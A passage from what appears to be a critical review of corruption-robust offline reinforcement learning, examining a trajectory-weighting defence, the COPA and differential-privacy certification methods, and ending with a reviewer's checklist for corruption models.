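The weights are meant to make the main dataset count as if it were clean. When corrupted trajectories never resemble clean ones, this requires a weight of $1/(1-c)$ for each clean trajectory, where $c$ is the fraction of trajectories corrupted. The upper limit of 2 is therefore high enough only up to $c$ = 50%. Beyond that, the error bound contains a bias term, given here as a multiple of the largest possible loss:

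| Corrupted trajectories | Ideal weight | Weight used | Bias term in the final bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 40% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 100% | Undefined | – | Theorem does not apply |

The lower limit of 0.001 adds a negligible amount. At 80%, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. Pandian and Baheri state the condition on the upper limit correctly and note that it makes the bound independent of the contamination rate, but they keep the upper limit at 2 in all their experiments.

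The method could still work above 50% contamination, although the theorem does not predict that it will. With a perfect discriminator and 80% contamination, each clean trajectory has weight 2 and each false one 0.001, so the false ones carry only 0.2% of the total weight and the policy would learn almost entirely from clean data. Good scores at 60% and 80% are therefore plausible.

The largest gains in the study, up to 200%, occur at 100% corruption. They are hard to explain because the main dataset then contains no clean trajectory for the discriminator to find. If every trajectory has the minimum weight, the method reduces to ordinary cloning. Yet with false actions on HalfCheetah, Pandian and Baheri report a return above 10,000 for their method and about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. The discriminator might favour trajectories with milder noise, but the noise has the same distribution at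 every step, so long trajectories should hardly differ in how noisy they are. A leak of reference trajectories into the policy's training data would produce such a result, but Pandian and Baheri say that they use the reference set only for the weights.

### Two more checks

Pandian and Baheri report that ordinary cloning loses 40% to 50% of its performance when they shuffle the next states in every trajectory, although false next states should not affect it. Their code may store each state only once, so that shuffling the next states also separates states from their actions. If so, the test's label is misleading.

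The raw returns are also too high for medium data. On Walker2d, the weighted method gets returns of 6,000 to 6,500, and ordinary cloning starts at about 6,500 before falling to 4,500. D4RL normalises Walker2d scores using an expert return of about 4,592. A policy cloned from medium data should score well below that, so the study probably used different data or a different version of the simulator. Its scores can't be compared with the D4RL results in other papers.

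The experiments give some support to the claim that weighting trajectories by their resemblance to a trusted sample usually beats treating them all alike, when the sample is large and up to about 80% of the other trajectories are corrupted in these four ways. They cannot show that weighting beats cloning the trusted sample, or that the method works without clean data in the main dataset. The state and reward tests add little, since the state noise is tiny and cloning ignores rewards.

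### Attacking the defence

All of Pandian and Baheri's corruptions follow fixed rules that don't depend on the discriminator. An attacker who knew about the discriminator could change only the few most important actions in a trajectory, such as those just before a fall. The trajectory would still resemble the reference set and keep a high weight.

Yang and colleagues use an optimising adversary, but it targets the value estimates of an EDAC agent. To test Robust IQL properly, the attacker should train a Robust IQL agent on the clean data, search for changes that harm it, retrain the agent on the corrupted data, and repeat the search against the new agent. The attacker could also give similar false next states to most records of a rare situation, in which case the Huber loss offers no protection. The Q-networks would then produce similar false values, so taking a low quantile of them would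 hardly lower the estimate.

No general method exists for designing such an attack, because the right attack depends on how the defence decides what to trust. A paper should describe each attack tried and how much computing it used. Failure to break a defence after trying only one or two ideas is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

### Certifying a number of poisoned trajectories

A certificate removes the need to guess the attack. It guarantees a result for every possible change to the data, as long as the number of changes stays within a limit. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, introduced the first such method for offline reinforcement learning. It works in four steps:

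1. Assign each trajectory to one of $u$ groups by a fixed rule that depends only on the trajectory itself. For video games, the rule adds up all the pixel values, divides by $u$ and uses the remainder.
2. Train a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, let the policies vote, and take the action with the most votes.
4. Calculate how many policies would have to change their vote before the result changed.

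Adding or deleting a trajectory affects one group and therefore at most one vote. Suppose nine policies vote, with seven for braking and two for accelerating. If an attacker corrupts two groups and turns two votes, braking still wins by 5 to 4. A third turned vote would reverse the decision. The state therefore tolerates

$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{7-2}{2} \right\rfloor = 2$$

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If accelerating wins ties, the method subtracts one more vote before dividing, which makes no difference here.) Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the new version may belong to a different group. The example therefore tolerates two added trajectories but only one replaced one.

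The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker chooses the changes, even if the attacker knows the grouping rule. It also works in reverse, and if the owner's data already contain at most two such changes, the policies' decision in this state is the same as it would have been with the true data. But the guarantee covers only whether the action stays the same, so a policy that always accelerates would be perfectly stable and might still be dangerous.

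Decisions are least robust when the vote is close. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, six policies split 3 to 3 and a tie-breaking rule decides, so the decision tolerates no changes. They suggest adding up the votes over several recent states. In the example, the last seven states together give 36 votes to 6, and the decision then tolerates two changes. This suits games in which the right action changes slowly, such as Freeway, but it harms performance elsewhere. With 50 groups and votes from four states, one learner's return fell from 60 to 15 in Breakout and from 29 to 13 in a driving task.

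### The price of a certificate

Each policy trains on only a small part of the data, such as 20 trajectories when 1,000 are split into 50 groups. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with COPA. With 50 groups, COPA's return was 16.4 in Freeway, against 20.1 for an unprotected learner, and 326 in Breakout, against 385. In exchange, the average decision tolerated about ten changes in Freeway and seven in Breakout. Even a unanimous vote of 50 tolerates only 25 changes, however large the dataset is.

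Wu and colleagues also certify a minimum return by searching through every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause. The search requires an environment without randomness, and the number of sequences grows so quickly that they stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. The method also requires discrete actions. It cannot certify policies that control a hopping robot, for example, because 50 policies would output 50 slightly different torques, and each torque would get only one vote.

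The method of Liu, Cullen and colleagues avoids these limits with differential privacy, a technique for training on sensitive data. Random noise during training ensures that a few trajectories can only slightly change the probability of any outcome. If $J$ is the expected return with clean data and $b$ is the largest possible return, the expected return after poisoning is at least

$$e^{-\epsilon}(J - b\rho),$$

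where $\rho$ is a small probability and $\epsilon$ grows with the number of poisoned trajectories. For $J$ = 16, $b$ = 30, $\rho$ = 0.001 and $\epsilon$ = 0.5, the guaranteed return is 9.7. More noise makes $\epsilon$ smaller but lowers $J$. On HalfCheetah, the return fell from 96.5 without noise to 83.4 at the highest noise level.

According to the abstract, performance drops by no more than 50% with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. These percentages exaggerate the difference because they depend on the size of the dataset. COPA's votes determine how many changes it tolerates, and the same number of changes is a smaller percentage of a larger dataset. COPA's figure must come from a much larger dataset than the paper's Freeway dataset, which has 976 trajectories, because 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory. At similar returns, the average decision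 under the paper's method tolerated 59 changed trajectories in Freeway, compared with 10 for COPA, but only 7.6 in Breakout, compared with 6.6 for COPA.

Neither certificate covers the usual benchmark corruption. If 1% of the records are falsified at random, a trajectory of 1,000 steps has about a 0.00004 probability of containing no false records. Nearly all trajectories then count as poisoned, far more than either method tolerates. Certificates of this kind suit threats such as a contributor who supplies a few entirely false recordings.

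### A reviewer's checklist

The most neglected test is comparing the corruption model with real errors, such as a log of the differences between a robot's sensor and a second one that measures the same quantity. Suppose the log shows errors in 2% of the readings, always upwards and in runs of about 300. A model that puts uniform noise in a random 30% of the records differs from these errors in rate, direction and grouping.

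The experimenter can then add the logged errors to a clean simulated dataset and train the same learners on that dataset and on one with synthetic errors at the same rate. If the learners rank in the same order on both, the synthetic errors are a useful substitute for the logged ones, even if they look different. For preference labels or reference answers, the experimenter can carefully recheck a sample instead of using a second sensor, as Zhu and Kang did when they corrected database queries by hand.

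A reviewer can apply these questions to any corruption model:

1. Who or what causes the errors, and can that source change the parts of the record that the model changes?
2. Does the corruption rate count records, trajectories, labels or single entries, and does the paper report it separately from the size of the changes?
3. Can another team recreate the same corrupted files, and did every learner train on them?
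4. Which tests can affect each learner at all, and does behaviour cloning stay unchanged where it should?
5. Are there scores for clean data and, if the method uses a trusted sample, for a policy trained on that sample alone?
6. Could a user choose the settings without knowing the corruption or seeing the clean score?
7. Do the results cover several rates and scales, each part of the record and the mixture, and does any theorem cited in support apply over the same range?
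8. Did anyone attack the method with full knowledge of how it works?
9. How do the synthetic errors compare with logged real ones in frequency, size, direction and clustering, and do the learners rank in the same order on both?
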